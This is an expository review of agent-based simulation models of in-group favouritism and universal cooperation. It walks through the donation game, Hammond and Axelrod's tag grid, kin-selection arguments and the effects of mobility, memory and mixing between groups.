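# When universal cooperation beats in-group favouritism in agent models

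## The standard model and why favouritism is its usual outcome

In-group favouritism means helping members of one's own group and withholding the same help from outsiders. Psychologists have found it in field studies and laboratory experiments, sometimes between groups that the experimenter had just made up. To study how it could spread, theorists use agent-based models, which are computer simulations of many simple agents. Each agent follows a fixed rule of behaviour, and the more successful rules become more common over time. The simulated populations often settle on in-group favouritism, even though every agent would do better if they all helped everyone.

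Favouritism usually wins in these models because evolution compares agents with their rivals, and an agent that takes help from outsiders without returning it does better than the outsiders who helped it. The full explanation depends on the details of who meets whom, and changing those details can undo favouritism.

### The donation game and the four strategies

Most of the models rest on the donation game, in which an agent that helps loses an amount c and gives the other agent a larger benefit b. If both agents help, each gets b − c, and if both refuse, they get nothing (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023, *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*). With c = 1 and b = 3, mutual help gives each agent 2 points. But whatever its partner does, an agent gets one point more by refusing than by helping, so in a single encounter each does best to refuse, and both end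 up with zero.

Strategies then spread by differential copying. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, distinguish a biological version, where successful agents have more offspring, from a cultural one, where others imitate them more often. A common formula for the cultural version has a learner with payoff π_L look at a role model with payoff π_R and adopt the role model's strategy with probability

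1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_R − π_L))),

where β measures how sensitive learners are to payoff differences. At β = 0 the learner tosses a coin; as β grows, it copies only agents that did better than itself. Only the difference between the two payoffs enters the formula. How well the population does as a whole plays no part.

Suppose agents meet partners at random and a share x of the population helps. A helper then earns xb − c on average, and a refuser earns xb. Because helpers earn c less at every value of x, helping dies out and average income falls to zero. Helping can spread only with some assortment, meaning that agents with the same strategy meet more often than they would by chance. If a helper's partner helps with probability p and a refuser's partner helps with probability q, helpers earn more than refusers when p − q exceeds c/b. With the numbers above, this difference must exceed one third.

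A tag is an observable marker, such as a colour, that agents use to recognise group membership. It does not necessarily show how an agent behaves. An agent that can see tags can have one rule (cooperate or defect) for its own colour and a separate rule for all other colours, which gives four strategies. The names of these strategies vary considerably between papers.

| Strategy | Own tag | Other tags | Other names in the literature |
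|---|---|---|---|
| Universal cooperator | helps | helps | humanitarian, altruist |
| Ethnocentric agent | helps | refuses | intra-tag cooperator |
| Selfish agent | refuses | refuses | defector, egoist |
| Helper of outsiders only | refuses | helps | traitor, cosmopolitan |

### One round of Hammond and Axelrod's model

The political scientists Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published the standard model in 2006 in *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism*. It uses a 50-by-50 grid whose edges wrap around, so every site has four neighbours. Each agent has one of four colours. The grid starts empty, and each round has four steps.

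Each round begins with immigration, when one agent with a random colour and a random strategy appears on a random empty site. In the interaction step, every agent starts with a 12 percent chance of reproducing and plays one donation game with each neighbour. Giving help lowers an agent's chance by one percentage point, and receiving help raises it by three. In the reproduction step, agents take turns in random order, and each has its resulting chance of placing a copy of itself on an adjacent empty site, if there is one. The copy inherits the parent's colour and both of its rules, but each of these three traits has a half-percent chance of mutating. Finally, every agent has a 10 percent chance of dying, and deaths free sites for the next round.

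Agents in this model have no memory and never move. The rules don't favour an agent's own colour, since a random immigrant is as likely to help only other colours as to help only its own.

Hammond and Axelrod ran the model for 2,000 rounds at a time and averaged the results over the last 100. By then, 76 percent of agents were ethnocentric, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. Universal cooperators made up about 15 percent, selfish agents about 8, and agents that helped only outsiders about 2. Cooperation was still common, at 74 percent of all acts, because agents of the same colour cluster together. Once the grid is full, slightly under a fifth of encounters are between agents of different colours, so an agent that refuses every outsider still helps most of the time. Most refusals occur at the borders between colours.

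The result does not depend on the exact settings. Hammond and Axelrod halved and doubled the cost of helping, the number of colours, the mutation rate, the immigration rate, the width of the grid and the length of the run. They write that the ethnocentric share was two thirds or more throughout, but their table shows 62 percent when the cost was doubled, so that an agent lost 2 points to give 3. Favouritism also remained the dominant strategy when agents misjudged 10 percent of the time whether a neighbour shared their colour.

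Other groups have since reproduced this result. *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited* (De, Gelfand and colleagues, 2015) reproduced the four-colour version, including a brief early period in which universal cooperators are abundant. *Evolution of ethnocentrism on undirected and directed Barabási-Albert networks* (Lima, Hadzibeganovic and Stauffer, 2009) first replicated the model on the square grid, then moved it to networks in which a few agents have very many links and most have few. Ethnocentric agents became common there too, with both sexual and asexual reproduction, though how far favouritism spread depended heavily on the network's structure.

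### Why ethnocentric regions expand

Agents in this model help each other because offspring settle next to their parents. A helper's neighbours are mostly relatives with the same strategy, so helpers mostly meet other helpers, as they must for helping to survive. The colours only determine which agents are denied help. If one removes the colours but keeps the grid, about 80 percent of agents still end up as helpers. About 86 percent end up selfish, and only about 10 percent ethnocentric, if one keeps the colours but draws each agent's four partners at random from the whole population.

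Early in a run, ethnocentric agents and universal cooperators do about equally well, and chance decides which is ahead. Small patches of relatives grow in open space, so almost every neighbour has the same colour, and the two strategies behave identically toward their own colour. In one set of 50 runs, universal cooperators were clearly ahead for part of the early rounds in 16 runs, ethnocentric agents led from early on in another 16, and neither had a clear lead in the remaining 18. All 50 runs ended up strongly ethnocentric. The shift to ethnocentrism came at around round 300, when the grid had filled and patches of different colours had met.

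Ethnocentric agents gain ground from universal cooperators at the border between patches. Suppose each border agent has three neighbours of its own colour and one of another. If both patches consist of universal cooperators, each border agent has a 20 percent chance of reproducing, made up of the basic 12 percent plus a net 2 points from each of four exchanges. If one patch is ethnocentric instead, its border agent receives 3 points from the cooperator opposite without helping in return, which brings its chance to 21 percent. The cooperator loses 1 point by helping and drops to 17 percent. When a neighbour dies and a site opens between them, the ethnocentric agent is more likely to fill it and move the border by one site. Once the universal cooperators are gone and ethnocentric agents face each other across the border, each has an 18 percent chance. Both would do better at the 20 percent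 of universal cooperation, but neither side can get back there alone, since an agent that starts helping across the border falls to 17 percent and raises its rival to 21.

A grid that admits only universal cooperators supports about 1,700 agents, compared with about 1,600 when it admits only ethnocentric agents and about 660 when it admits only selfish ones. Judged by population size, universal cooperation is therefore the best arrangement for everybody, by a modest margin, but it still loses to favouritism when the strategies compete.

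Universal cooperators lose out to ethnocentric agents, which help their own group and refuse to help others, rather than to selfish agents. Researchers have disagreed about whether the ethnocentric strategy wins because it is better at keeping selfish agents in check, but the most direct evidence indicates that both strategies can hold them off. Universal cooperators took about 84 percent of the population in runs that barred ethnocentric agents, and ethnocentric agents took about 89 percent in runs that barred universal cooperators. The chances of reproducing at the border between groups fit this result. A selfish agent that exploits one universal cooperator across the border has only a 15 percent chance, because its own selfish relatives give it nothing, while its victim still has a 17 percent chance.

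Ethnocentric agents also gain by not helping outsiders in models without a grid. In *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations*, Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han (2025) analysed the four strategies in a large, well-mixed population with K tags, under weak selection, which means that payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom. They used the snowdrift game, which is milder than the donation game because two helpers split the cost and a lone helper still comes out ahead. In their solution, ethnocentric agents are the most abundant type whatever the payoffs. Their lead over universal cooperators is proportional to c(1 − 1/K) and doesn't depend on the benefit b. When tags are equally common, 1 − 1/K is the chance that a random partner is an outsider. The lead therefore comes from the cost that ethnocentric agents avoid by not helping outsiders,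 and universal cooperators can compete only if something offsets that cost.

It is doubtful how far this applies to ethnic favouritism among people. On Hammond and Axelrod's grid, a neighbour of the same colour is descended from the same immigrant 89 percent of the time, so colour is a fairly reliable sign of kinship. When the model also includes agents that can detect descent directly, they make up about 76 percent of the population and ethnocentric agents fall to about 16 percent. A sceptic can fairly say that the model shows favouritism towards relatives, with colour only marking who they are. This objection weakens the model as an account of how people come to treat strangers, and it is a good reason to ask what happens when colour stops tracking ancestry, for instance because it mutates often. It does not affect the argument about the border between groups, which requires only two groups,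 help that crosses the border in one direction, and copying that favours whoever is ahead.

### Three outcomes when favouritism declines

Many models reduce the share of ethnocentric agents. Different strategies replace them in different models, so papers that report "less ethnocentrism" can be describing quite different outcomes.

Universal cooperators sometimes win, though this is the rarest outcome. Zhang and colleagues also put their four strategies on a grid where 30 percent of the sites are permanently uninhabitable and agents imitate their highest-scoring neighbour. Ethnocentric agents dominated in most conditions, and at a moderate cost of helping they did so regardless of the number of tags or the layout of the gaps. But with eight tags, a low cost of helping and gaps scattered thinly over the grid, universal cooperators reached nearly 90 percent. In similar conditions they could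 come out ahead even when selfish agents initially outnumbered them four or five to one. With two or four tags, or with the gaps clustered into barriers, universal cooperators lost their lead.

In other models, conditional cooperators win. These agents ignore tags but still discriminate, helping each partner or not according to what that partner has done. De and colleagues added two things to the Hammond-Axelrod grid: a memory of past encounters, and mobility, the chance per time step that an agent moves to a random empty site. Without movement, agents that judged partners by their group made up 75 percent of the population, and most of them helped their own colour and refused the others. Once mobility passed 2 percent per step, agents that judged partners individually made up about 80 percent. Around 70 percent of those played tit-for-tat, which repeats whatever the partner did last time.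 Such a population can look just like one of universal cooperators, since everybody helps everybody as long as nobody defects. But when a selfish agent arrives, a universal cooperator loses c at every meeting with it, while a tit-for-tat player that opened with help loses c only once.

Sometimes favouritism disappears because nobody helps anyone. In the same model, when mobility rose above 10 percent per step, cooperation broke down and most agents defected. Zhang and colleagues found that selfish agents similarly replaced ethnocentric ones when there were only two tags, helping required a large sacrifice and gaps were tightly clustered. These outcomes remove bias, since insiders and outsiders are treated alike, but they are worse than favouritism, under which agents at least helped their own group. The share of ethnocentric agents is therefore of little use without separate rates of help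 within and between groups.

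## What helping an outsider must bring back

Universal cooperators differ from ethnocentric agents only in that they help outsiders, losing c each time. They can therefore win only if this help brings back more than c.

### The payoff condition

Take one agent of each kind, both with the same tag, and compare what they get from an encounter with an outsider. Suppose the outsider helps the universal cooperator with probability p and the ethnocentric agent with probability q. Helping can also have later consequences: an agent that helped may receive help it would otherwise have missed, or escape a punishment. Let s be the average value of these consequences per act of help. The universal cooperator then gets pb − c + s, and the ethnocentric agent gets qb. If a stands for the difference p − q, the universal cooperator does better when

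a·b + s > c.

The mixing rate, the share of encounters between members of different groups, affects the size of the gap between the two strategies but not which one is ahead. The gap is a fifth as large when a tenth of encounters cross group lines as when half do. If universal cooperators are declining, reducing contact between groups only slows the decline, unless it also changes a or s.

With b = 3, c = 1 and no later consequences, a must exceed one third. For instance, if outsiders help ethnocentric agents 20 percent of the time, they must help universal cooperators more than 53 percent of the time. If a is zero, s must exceed 1. It does if an agent loses one later act of help, worth 3 points, after half of its refusals to help outsiders, because helping then saves it 1.5 points on average. A fine of 4 points on one refusal in five is too small, since helping then saves only 0.8 points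 on average.

Agents see only tags, so an outsider that helps everyone also helps ethnocentric agents. Outsiders can still help universal cooperators more often, because a depends on who meets whom. It is positive when universal cooperators have more universal cooperators among the outsiders they meet than ethnocentric agents do, for example because cooperative patches of different colours tend to lie side by side. By contrast, s depends on what the agent itself did. One source of s is reputation. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012) describes how an agent may help to gain a good name and receive help from others afterwards. Tit-for-tat players are another source, because they refuse to help whoever refused them.

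### The test against selfish agents

Universal cooperators must also do better than selfish agents, which never incur c. Averaged over all encounters, including those within the group, b times the extra help that a universal cooperator receives, plus s, must exceed c.

Suppose helpers cluster, so that members of an agent's own group help it 50 percentage points more often if it is a helper than if it is selfish, while outsiders help both kinds equally often. If a fifth of encounters cross group lines, the average difference is 40 points. This is above the one-third threshold, so universal cooperators beat selfish agents, though they still lose to ethnocentric ones. If half of encounters cross group lines, the average falls to 25 points and universal cooperators lose to both. Ethnocentric agents beat selfish agents in either case because they help only within their own group, where the difference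 is 50 points.

Agents that help only outsiders can also win. For example, they win if partners are random and a penalty that applies only to refusing outsiders makes s equal to 1.2. Universal cooperators then beat ethnocentric agents by 0.2 points at each encounter with an outsider, but they still lose a full point whenever they help their own group.

*The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (Kroumi, 2026) finds that cooperation is harder to sustain when cooperators discriminate less. Everyone meets everyone, and offspring inherit a strategy and a set of visible traits, with occasional mutations. A cooperator helps with probability e^(−αd), where d is the number of steps between its partner's traits and its own, and α measures how sharply it discriminates. Selection is weak, and it favours cooperation if cooperators average more than half the population. The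 b/c ratio required for this falls steadily as α rises, so cooperation is easiest to sustain when cooperators help only exact matches. As α approaches zero, cooperators help everyone and the required ratio grows without limit, because selfish agents then receive as much help as cooperators do.

### Hamilton's rule and payoffs that do not add up

The payoff condition closely resembles Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. By that rule, a costly helping trait spreads when rb > c, where r is the genetic relatedness between the giver and the recipient. If s is zero, a takes the place of r. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) explains that such a trait spreads because its carriers receive more benefits through related individuals than non-carriers do, and the difference outweighs the cost of helping.

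The condition is only a sketch because it assumes that payoffs are additive: helping always lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b, whatever the other agent does. Biologists agree that the classical rule works in that case. When the effects of two agents' behaviour depend on each other, van Veelen adds further terms, which can vary with how common the trait is. Suppose that c = 1, partners meet at random, and two agents who help each other each receive an extra 2 points. Helping then gives the higher payoff only if more than half the population already helps, so no single threshold for a can describe such a game.

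The snowdrift game that Zhang and colleagues used, in which two helpers split the cost, departs from the sketch in the opposite direction. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping a refuser earns 2 points more than refusing it, while helping another helper earns half a point less than refusing it. Without tags and with random partners, a large population settles at 80 percent helpers in this game, but at none in the donation game. This difference probably helped universal cooperators succeed in some of their low-cost runs, so those runs are weak evidence about the donation game.

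### How often outsiders share an agent's strategy

On the standard grid, agents have no memory and nobody punishes anyone, so s is zero and only a matters. Kinship gives a rough idea of how large a is. At the end of standard runs, the links between neighbours divide as follows, counting agents as relatives if they descend from the same immigrant.

| Share of all links | Relatives | Non-relatives |
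|---|---|---|
| Same colour | 71.2% | 8.7% |
| Different colours | 3.5% | 16.6% |

Relatives therefore make up 89 percent of an agent's neighbours in its own group, but only about 17 percent of its neighbours in other groups (3.5 out of 20.1). If relatives always shared a strategy and other agents matched only by chance, these percentages would be the agent's extra chances of meeting its own strategy. The figure is far above the required one third for insiders and below it for outsiders, so an agent does better by helping insiders and refusing outsiders.

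This is a rough calculation, since relatives need not share a strategy. For example, a selfish mutant in a patch of helpers behaves differently from its relatives. Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen (2004), in *Altruism via kin-selection strategies that rely on arbitrary tags*, measured the quantity more directly. They used a variant of the model in which 2,000 agents always occupy 80 percent of the grid, and they applied Hamilton's rule separately to neighbours with the same tag and neighbours with different tags. For neighbours with the same tag, they measured how closely an agent's rule for treating its own group predicted its neighbour's. For neighbours with different tags, they did the same with the rule for treating outsiders, which amounts to measuring a.

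After 2,000 rounds, relatedness was 0.33 between neighbours with the same tag and −0.05 (standard error 0.07) between neighbours with different tags, so a was indistinguishable from zero. Agents that helped outsiders were no more likely than other agents to live next to outsiders that also helped outsiders, and their help brought them nothing back.

The 0.33 is almost exactly c/b, and Axelrod and colleagues offer an explanation. The figure was 0.63 after 25 rounds, which would have led nearly everyone to help their own group if it had lasted. But as patches grew, more offspring had to settle at some distance from their parents, even within the same patch. Neighbours became less alike, until helping one's own group was only just worthwhile.

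### Cooperation when agents cannot see tags

Agents that cannot see tags have to treat all neighbours alike, so they cannot favour their own group. Whether cooperation survives depends mainly on the ratio of the helper's loss to the recipient's gain, c/b. When this ratio is one third, as in the standard model, about 80 percent of agents still help without tags. Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, even found that removing groups increased cooperation.

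The picture changes when help is expensive. Hammond and Axelrod (2006), in *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive*, compared the model with and without tags and recorded what share of all choices were to help:

| Condition | With tags | Without tags |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cost (c = 1, b = 3) | 74% | 75% |
| Doubled cost (c = 2, b = 3) | 56% | 14% |
| Standard cost, half of encounters at random | 58% | 44% |

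At the standard cost, favouritism does not increase the total amount of help. More agents help somebody when there are tags (89 percent, against 74 percent without), but most of them refuse outsiders, so the two effects cancel out. At the doubled cost, cooperation falls by three quarters when the tags are removed.

At the standard cost, a universal cooperator with one selfish neighbour across the border between patches has a 17 percent chance of reproducing, compared with 15 percent for that neighbour, so the cooperators gain ground. At the doubled cost, an exchange of help raises each side's chance by only 1 percentage point. The cooperator's chance drops to 13 percent (12 + 3 − 2) while the selfish agent's stays at 15, so the selfish agents gain ground instead.

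In this example, three of a cooperator's four neighbours are helpers, compared with one of a selfish agent's four. The difference is one half, so the cooperators hold the border only while c is less than half of b. Hammond and Axelrod's simulations without tags came surprisingly close to this threshold. Helpers made up at least half the population as long as c was no more than 47 percent of b. The close match is partly luck, because borders in the simulations are ragged.

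With tags, the limit rose to 78 percent. An ethnocentric agent gives nothing to selfish agents of another colour, so at the border, with the cost of helping doubled, it has a 15 percent chance of reproducing and they have a 12 percent chance. Tags don't protect it from selfish agents of its own colour. A selfish mutant among helpers of its own colour does better than any of them at first. But as its offspring multiply, they form a patch with few helpers left to exploit, which ethnocentric agents of another colour can then take over.

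If helping costs between 47 and 78 percent of the benefit, cooperation on this grid depends on discrimination, and hiding the tags would mostly replace favouritism with refusal to help anyone. These limits shift with how alike neighbours are. In the more crowded variant by Axelrod and colleagues, where offspring often settle further away, hiding the tags cut cooperation from 91 to 16 percent even at the standard cost.

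### The objection that the model only shows kin selection

This supports the sceptics' objection that the standard model is about kin selection (selection for traits that benefit relatives) and has little to do with groups. Axelrod and colleagues themselves describe the strategies as kin selection, and *Symmetry-based reciprocity*, which models cooperation between animals, also attributes the success of tag-based helpers to kin selection.

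Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011) provide the clearest experimental support in *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One’s Children Close Fuels It*. They ran the model with and without colours and, in each case, placed offspring either next to the parent or in a random cell. They ran each combination 30 times for 1,000 rounds at each of six levels of benefit. When offspring landed at random, cooperation never took hold, with or without colours. When offspring stayed close, cooperation rose to about the same peak with and without colours, and the colours made little difference for roughly the first 300 rounds.

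Once the grid was full, cooperation without colours began to decline unless the cost of helping was low relative to the benefit. The share of cooperative acts ended up over 40 percent higher with colours than without when the benefit was twice the cost, but under 10 percent higher when it was four times the cost. Kaznatcheev and Shultz conclude that offspring living near their parents create the cooperation, and that colour tags only help to maintain it. They explain the effect of the benefit-to-cost ratio with a simple rule: if the benefit is k times the cost, helping is worthwhile for a strategy as long as at least one in every k recipients carries it. At k = 4, helping is still worthwhile if three recipients lack the strategy for every one that carries it, but at k = 2 only one can lack it.

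The objection is correct about the standard grid. It is less damaging to the payoff condition, which requires agents to share a strategy, however they came to share it. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that the most general form of Hamilton's rule also covers relatedness that doesn't come from family ties. Its example is the greenbeard, a gene that lets its carriers recognise and favour one another. Imitation can have a similar effect, since neighbours who copy each other end up alike without common ancestors. In Zhang and colleagues' grid model, agents imitate instead of breeding, and favouritism still dominated in most conditions.

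Groups can also form without any inheritance from parents. In David Hales's model, agents have a fixed ethnicity but can join and leave cultural groups within a single generation. They can also change which markers they use to identify their in-group, and the fluid cultural markers become dominant. This shows that in-groups need not consist of relatives, but it doesn't make the standard model a sound account of ethnic bias. The objection still limits what one can infer from the standard grid, which gives no reason to expect favouritism where tags reveal little about how their bearers behave.

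### Two ways to change the outcome

Kaznatcheev and Shultz doubt that small changes to the grid could favour universal cooperators, because living near relatives benefits ethnocentric agents just as much. They expect a more drastic change would be needed, such as reducing agents' payoffs for the mental effort of telling groups apart. The payoff condition suggests two other kinds of change.

Contact between groups, tags that agents can change, wide tolerance and crosscutting identities can all make the tag less informative, which narrows the gap between what an agent can expect from insiders and from outsiders. If tags change often enough, an agent can even expect more from outsiders. But closing the gap doesn't guarantee cooperation. Once insiders and outsiders are equally likely to share its strategy, an agent does best to help everyone if that likelihood is high enough for the expected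 return to exceed what it gives up by helping, and to help nobody otherwise. Pairing agents at random makes insiders and outsiders equally unlikely to share an agent's strategy, and most agents then turn selfish.

Other mechanisms leave the tag unchanged and make helping outsiders worthwhile by raising s. These include reputations that carry across groups, groups that punish their own members, and outside enforcement. They don't require outsiders to share the helper's strategy, so they can work between strangers. But someone has to keep the records or carry out the punishment, and the payoff condition leaves out the burden of doing so.

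## Contact, movement and mixing between groups

Agents on the standard grid stay on one site for life, interact only with their four neighbours and place their offspring next to themselves, so they meet outsiders mainly at the borders between patches. Modellers have relaxed each of these restrictions. The changes all increase what people loosely call contact or mixing, but they affect assortment differently.

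When agents move, they leave their relatives and join strangers, so neighbours become less alike and relationships end sooner. If agents interact with more partners, or more distant ones, families stay in place but relatives make up a smaller share of each agent's encounters. If offspring settle far from their parents, families never form clusters, and helpers of any kind lose the assortment they depend on.

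More contact, movement or mixing between groups does not by itself ensure that universal cooperators benefit from helping outsiders. In most models where agents mix more but cannot remember individuals, favouritism either survives or gives way to selfishness. De and colleagues found widespread cooperation among mobile agents, but those agents also had a memory, and the winners were conditional cooperators.

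### More partners and more distant ones

On the grid, ethnocentric agents do best when each agent has six neighbours, where they make up 77 percent of the population. In larger neighbourhoods, more of an agent's partners are unrelated to it. At sixteen neighbours, ethnocentric and selfish agents each make up about 48 percent of the population, and the other two strategies together make up around 4 percent, so universal cooperators do not benefit from the decline in favouritism. Part of the decline may come from stronger selection, since an agent with sixteen neighbours plays four times as many games per round as an agent with four, while its basic chance of reproducing stays at 12 percent.

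One can test the effect of distant partners by placing agents on a ring, linking each to its nearest neighbours, and then redirecting some links to agents anywhere on the ring. A ring with a few such shortcuts is called a small-world network. On the unaltered ring, ethnocentric agents remain the most common type with up to 12 neighbours per agent. Redirecting 5 percent of the links raises this limit to 20, so a few shortcuts make favouritism more robust. The limit falls to 10 when 30 percent of the links are redirected, and to 4 when all of them are. Favouritism probably survives even when all links are redirected because offspring still settle on sites linked to their parents, however far away on the ring.

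Shortcuts can also reduce defection. In *Interplay between cooperation-enhancing mechanisms in evolutionary games with tag-mediated interactions*, Hadzibeganovic, Stauffer and Han (2018) found that agents in more diverse populations defected less often on a small-world network than on a regular lattice. The layout made little difference in less diverse populations.

Lima and colleagues studied networks in which a few agents have very many links. When links worked in both directions, 71 percent of agents ended up ethnocentric and 20 percent selfish. Less than half a percent were universal cooperators, compared with 8 percent on the square grid. When links worked in only one direction, each of the four strategies ended up with about a quarter of the population. New immigrants, whose strategies are random, arrive in the same proportions, so the even split probably means that success hardly affected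 which strategies spread, not that favouritism in particular lost its advantage.

Runs without fixed neighbours provide the clearest evidence that the mixing rate is not decisive. Agents drew partners from the whole population but gave extra weight to their own group. With a weight of 10, an agent was ten times as likely to pick a given insider as a given outsider. The table shows the final share of each strategy in percent.

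| Tags | Weight on own group | Selfish | Helps outsiders only | Ethnocentric | Universal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 62.8 | 15.1 | 16.2 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 58.5 | 24.5 | 11.1 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 53.9 | 17.7 | 21.0 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 42.8 | 32.4 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 99 | 26.7 | 15.9 | 37.1 | 20.3 |

With four equally common tags and an in-group weight of 10, about 77 percent of encounters take place within groups, close to the four fifths on the standard grid. In these runs, however, most agents end up selfish and only 11 percent ethnocentric, compared with 76 percent ethnocentric on the grid. On the grid, the same-tag agents that an agent meets are mostly relatives with the same strategy. In these runs they are a random sample of everyone with its tag, so meeting them more often does little to bring helpers together.

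Agents that help only outsiders become more common as the weight rises, because they rarely meet an outsider and so rarely have to help anyone. With 100 tags, few agents share each tag, and those that do often belong to one family. Tags then indicate ancestry again, and ethnocentric agents are once more the most common type.

In *The evolution of universal cooperation* (Gross, Meder and colleagues, 2023), interaction between groups allowed universal cooperation to evolve in a different kind of game. Agents could contribute to club goods, which benefit only the contributor's group, and to public goods, which benefit members of all groups. Larger groups made universal cooperation easier to evolve. Splitting the population into many small groups made it harder, and each additional group reduced the percentage of universal cooperators by 1.2 percent. The result does not carry over directly to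 the donation game, because a single contribution to a public good benefits insiders and outsiders alike, whereas a universal cooperator in the donation game gives up c again for each outsider it helps.

### Where offspring settle

Bausch made the standard model's assumptions about geography adjustable and found that small changes in where offspring settle greatly altered the chances of ethnocentric behaviour. He concludes that favouritism requires agents to be very likely to interact with close relatives, and that it does not depend on local interaction as such.

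Cooperation failed in Kaznatcheev and Shultz's runs with randomly placed offspring, which supports him. Agents still interacted only with adjacent neighbours, but those neighbours were no longer relatives. Scattering the offspring ended favouritism only because agents stopped helping anyone.

Dispersal could help universal cooperators if it moved some helpers into other groups while others stayed behind. This rarely happens on the standard grid. Offspring nearly always keep their parent's colour, so an agent that settles far away is still an insider to its relatives at home. Where group membership depends on residence, however, a migrant joins its new group, and its relatives at home become outsiders who share its strategy. This raises *a*, the extra chance that outsiders help an agent that helps them.

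How far individuals move should matter too, since short moves tend to place relatives in neighbouring groups that meet, while long moves scatter them. Rodrigues, Barker and Robinson (2023), in *The evolution of intergroup cooperation*, modelled groups with both local and long-distance dispersal and found that the type of dispersal strongly affects whether cooperation between groups evolves. They also note that animals from separate groups rarely cooperate actively. Most known cases are among primates and ants.

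Mating between groups breaks the link between a family and a colour. Lima and colleagues tested its effect by letting agents reproduce sexually with non-relatives. On the square grid, ethnocentric agents stayed at 77 percent. On two-way networks with a few highly connected agents, they fell from 71 to 43 percent, but selfish agents rose from 20 to 41 percent and universal cooperators reached only 4.5 percent.

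Mouri and Shultz (2015) are more optimistic about universal cooperation in *Cooperative Intergroup Mating Can Overcome Ethnocentrism in Diverse Populations*. Zhang and colleagues list their model among the few in which universal cooperators and ethnocentric agents coexist stably, though the universal cooperators do not take over.

### Mobile agents that remember individuals

De and colleagues added memory and mobility to the standard model and kept its payoffs, mutation rate and death rate. Each agent inherits a trait that determines how it uses its memory. A group-based agent has one rule for its own group and another for outsiders. An individual-based agent ignores tags and has a single rule. Each rule is one of four: always help, always refuse, tit-for-tat, or the opposite of tit-for-tat.

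Under tit-for-tat, an individual-based player repeats what its current partner last did to it, while a group-based player repeats the last action it received from any member of the partner's group. One agent's refusal to help can therefore lead a group-based player to refuse help to anyone in that agent's group.

In each step, an agent moves to a random empty site with probability m. De, Nau and Gelfand (2017), in *Using Game Theory to Study the Evolution of Cultural Norms*, instead describe the movers as swapping places with other agents. They also report that, in another model, mobility undermines agents that punish wrongdoers.

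De and colleagues averaged 100 runs of 30,000 steps for each value of the movement parameter m between 0 and 0.08. Group-based agents fell from 75 percent of the population without movement to about 20 percent once m passed 0.02. Individual-based tit-for-tat players then made up more than half of the population. The outcome was the same when De and colleagues filled the grid beforehand with clusters of group-based or individual-based agents.

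Little movement is needed. An agent lives for about ten steps on average, so at m = 0.02 only about one in six ever moves.

De and colleagues attribute the change to clusters breaking up. They counted how often a site and two of its adjacent neighbours all held agents with the same tag, and this became less common as mobility rose. Ethnocentric agents then meet fewer members of their own group who will help them. Members of the same group also become less likely to share a strategy, so tags are less useful for predicting how a partner will behave.

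Memory adds a penalty for refusing to help outsiders. Suppose m is 0.05 and two agents of different colours become neighbours. Each agent has a 10 percent chance of dying and a 5 percent chance of moving away in every step, so they stay together for about 3.7 rounds on average. The table shows what three kinds of agent earn on average from such a relationship, with c = 1, b = 3 and tit-for-tat players that start by helping.

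| Agent | From a tit-for-tat outsider | From a selfish outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric agent | 3 | 0 |
| Universal cooperator | 7.4 | −3.7 |
| Tit-for-tat player | 7.4 | −1 |

A tit-for-tat player helps the ethnocentric agent once, then refuses to help it again for as long as the two remain neighbours. In the payoff condition, tit-for-tat players raise s, the value of the later consequences of helping. Universal cooperators also benefit from this, but selfish agents harm them far more than they harm tit-for-tat players. Tit-for-tat therefore has the advantage as long as mutation and immigration keep supplying selfish agents.

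De and colleagues set aside the range above m = 0.1, where cooperation collapses, because that range does not resemble any stable human society. This is reasonable for their purposes, but they do not explain the collapse.

Shorter relationships are probably part of the reason. At m = 0.1, two neighbours stay together for 2.9 rounds on average, compared with 5.3 when nobody moves. If tit-for-tat players and selfish agents meet the same mix of partners, tit-for-tat does better once about 26 percent of those partners also play it, up from 12 percent without movement. This makes it harder for tit-for-tat to become established, but it should persist in a population where it is already common. Universal cooperators may contribute to the collapse. They do as well as tit-for-tat players as long as everyone helps, so they can multiply by chance, and selfish agents can then exploit them.

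De and colleagues added memory and movement to the same model, so movement may not explain the results by itself. Memory alone did not make most agents individual-based, since most were group-based when they had memory but did not move (m = 0). But every population in the comparison could contain individual-based agents, so the results do not show what effect movement would have without them.

A model by Hadzibeganovic and Xia (2016), which Zhang and colleagues summarise, comes closer to that test. Its agents could move but had only the four standard strategies, so none could respond to a partner's record. Movement weakened favouritism only when agents moved far enough from their original site. Favouritism weakened further when more immigrants arrived at once, although changing the immigration rate had made little difference in Hammond and Axelrod's runs. Ethnocentric agents still prevailed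 throughout. Movement without memory may therefore leave favouritism dominant, and these results give no reason to think it would bring universal help.

### Moving to join one's own group

De and colleagues model agents that move at random. They caution that mobility may not reduce favouritism when people move mainly to be among members of their own group, and they suggest that future models should include the reasons for moving.

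In *Transitions between homophilic and heterophilic modes of cooperation*, Ichinose, Saito and colleagues (2015) modelled agents with one of two tags on a grid that is 90 percent full. Each agent has a probability of helping its own tag, a probability of helping the other tag, and a preference about its neighbours' tags. An agent moves to a random empty site when too many of its neighbours don't match this preference. Agents copy all three traits from whichever neighbour scored highest, with small mutations.

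The outcome depended on how much an agent gained by refusing to help a partner that helped it. When refusing earned 10 percent more than mutual help, 91 of 100 runs ended in segregation, with agents living among and helping others with their own tag. In the segregated outcomes, agents typically moved when more than about 60 percent of their neighbours had the other tag. Agents therefore segregated without insisting on a uniform neighbourhood, much as fairly tolerant residents end up living apart in the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model.

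At a bonus of 26 percent, agents with the two tags mixed in a maze-like pattern and helped only those with the other tag. Selfish agents had been exploiting single-tag clusters, and helpers escaped the selfish agents by switching to partners with the other tag. At bonuses between 26 and 42 percent, agents also began by helping those with the other tag but later segregated again. Above 42 percent, the clusters disappeared.

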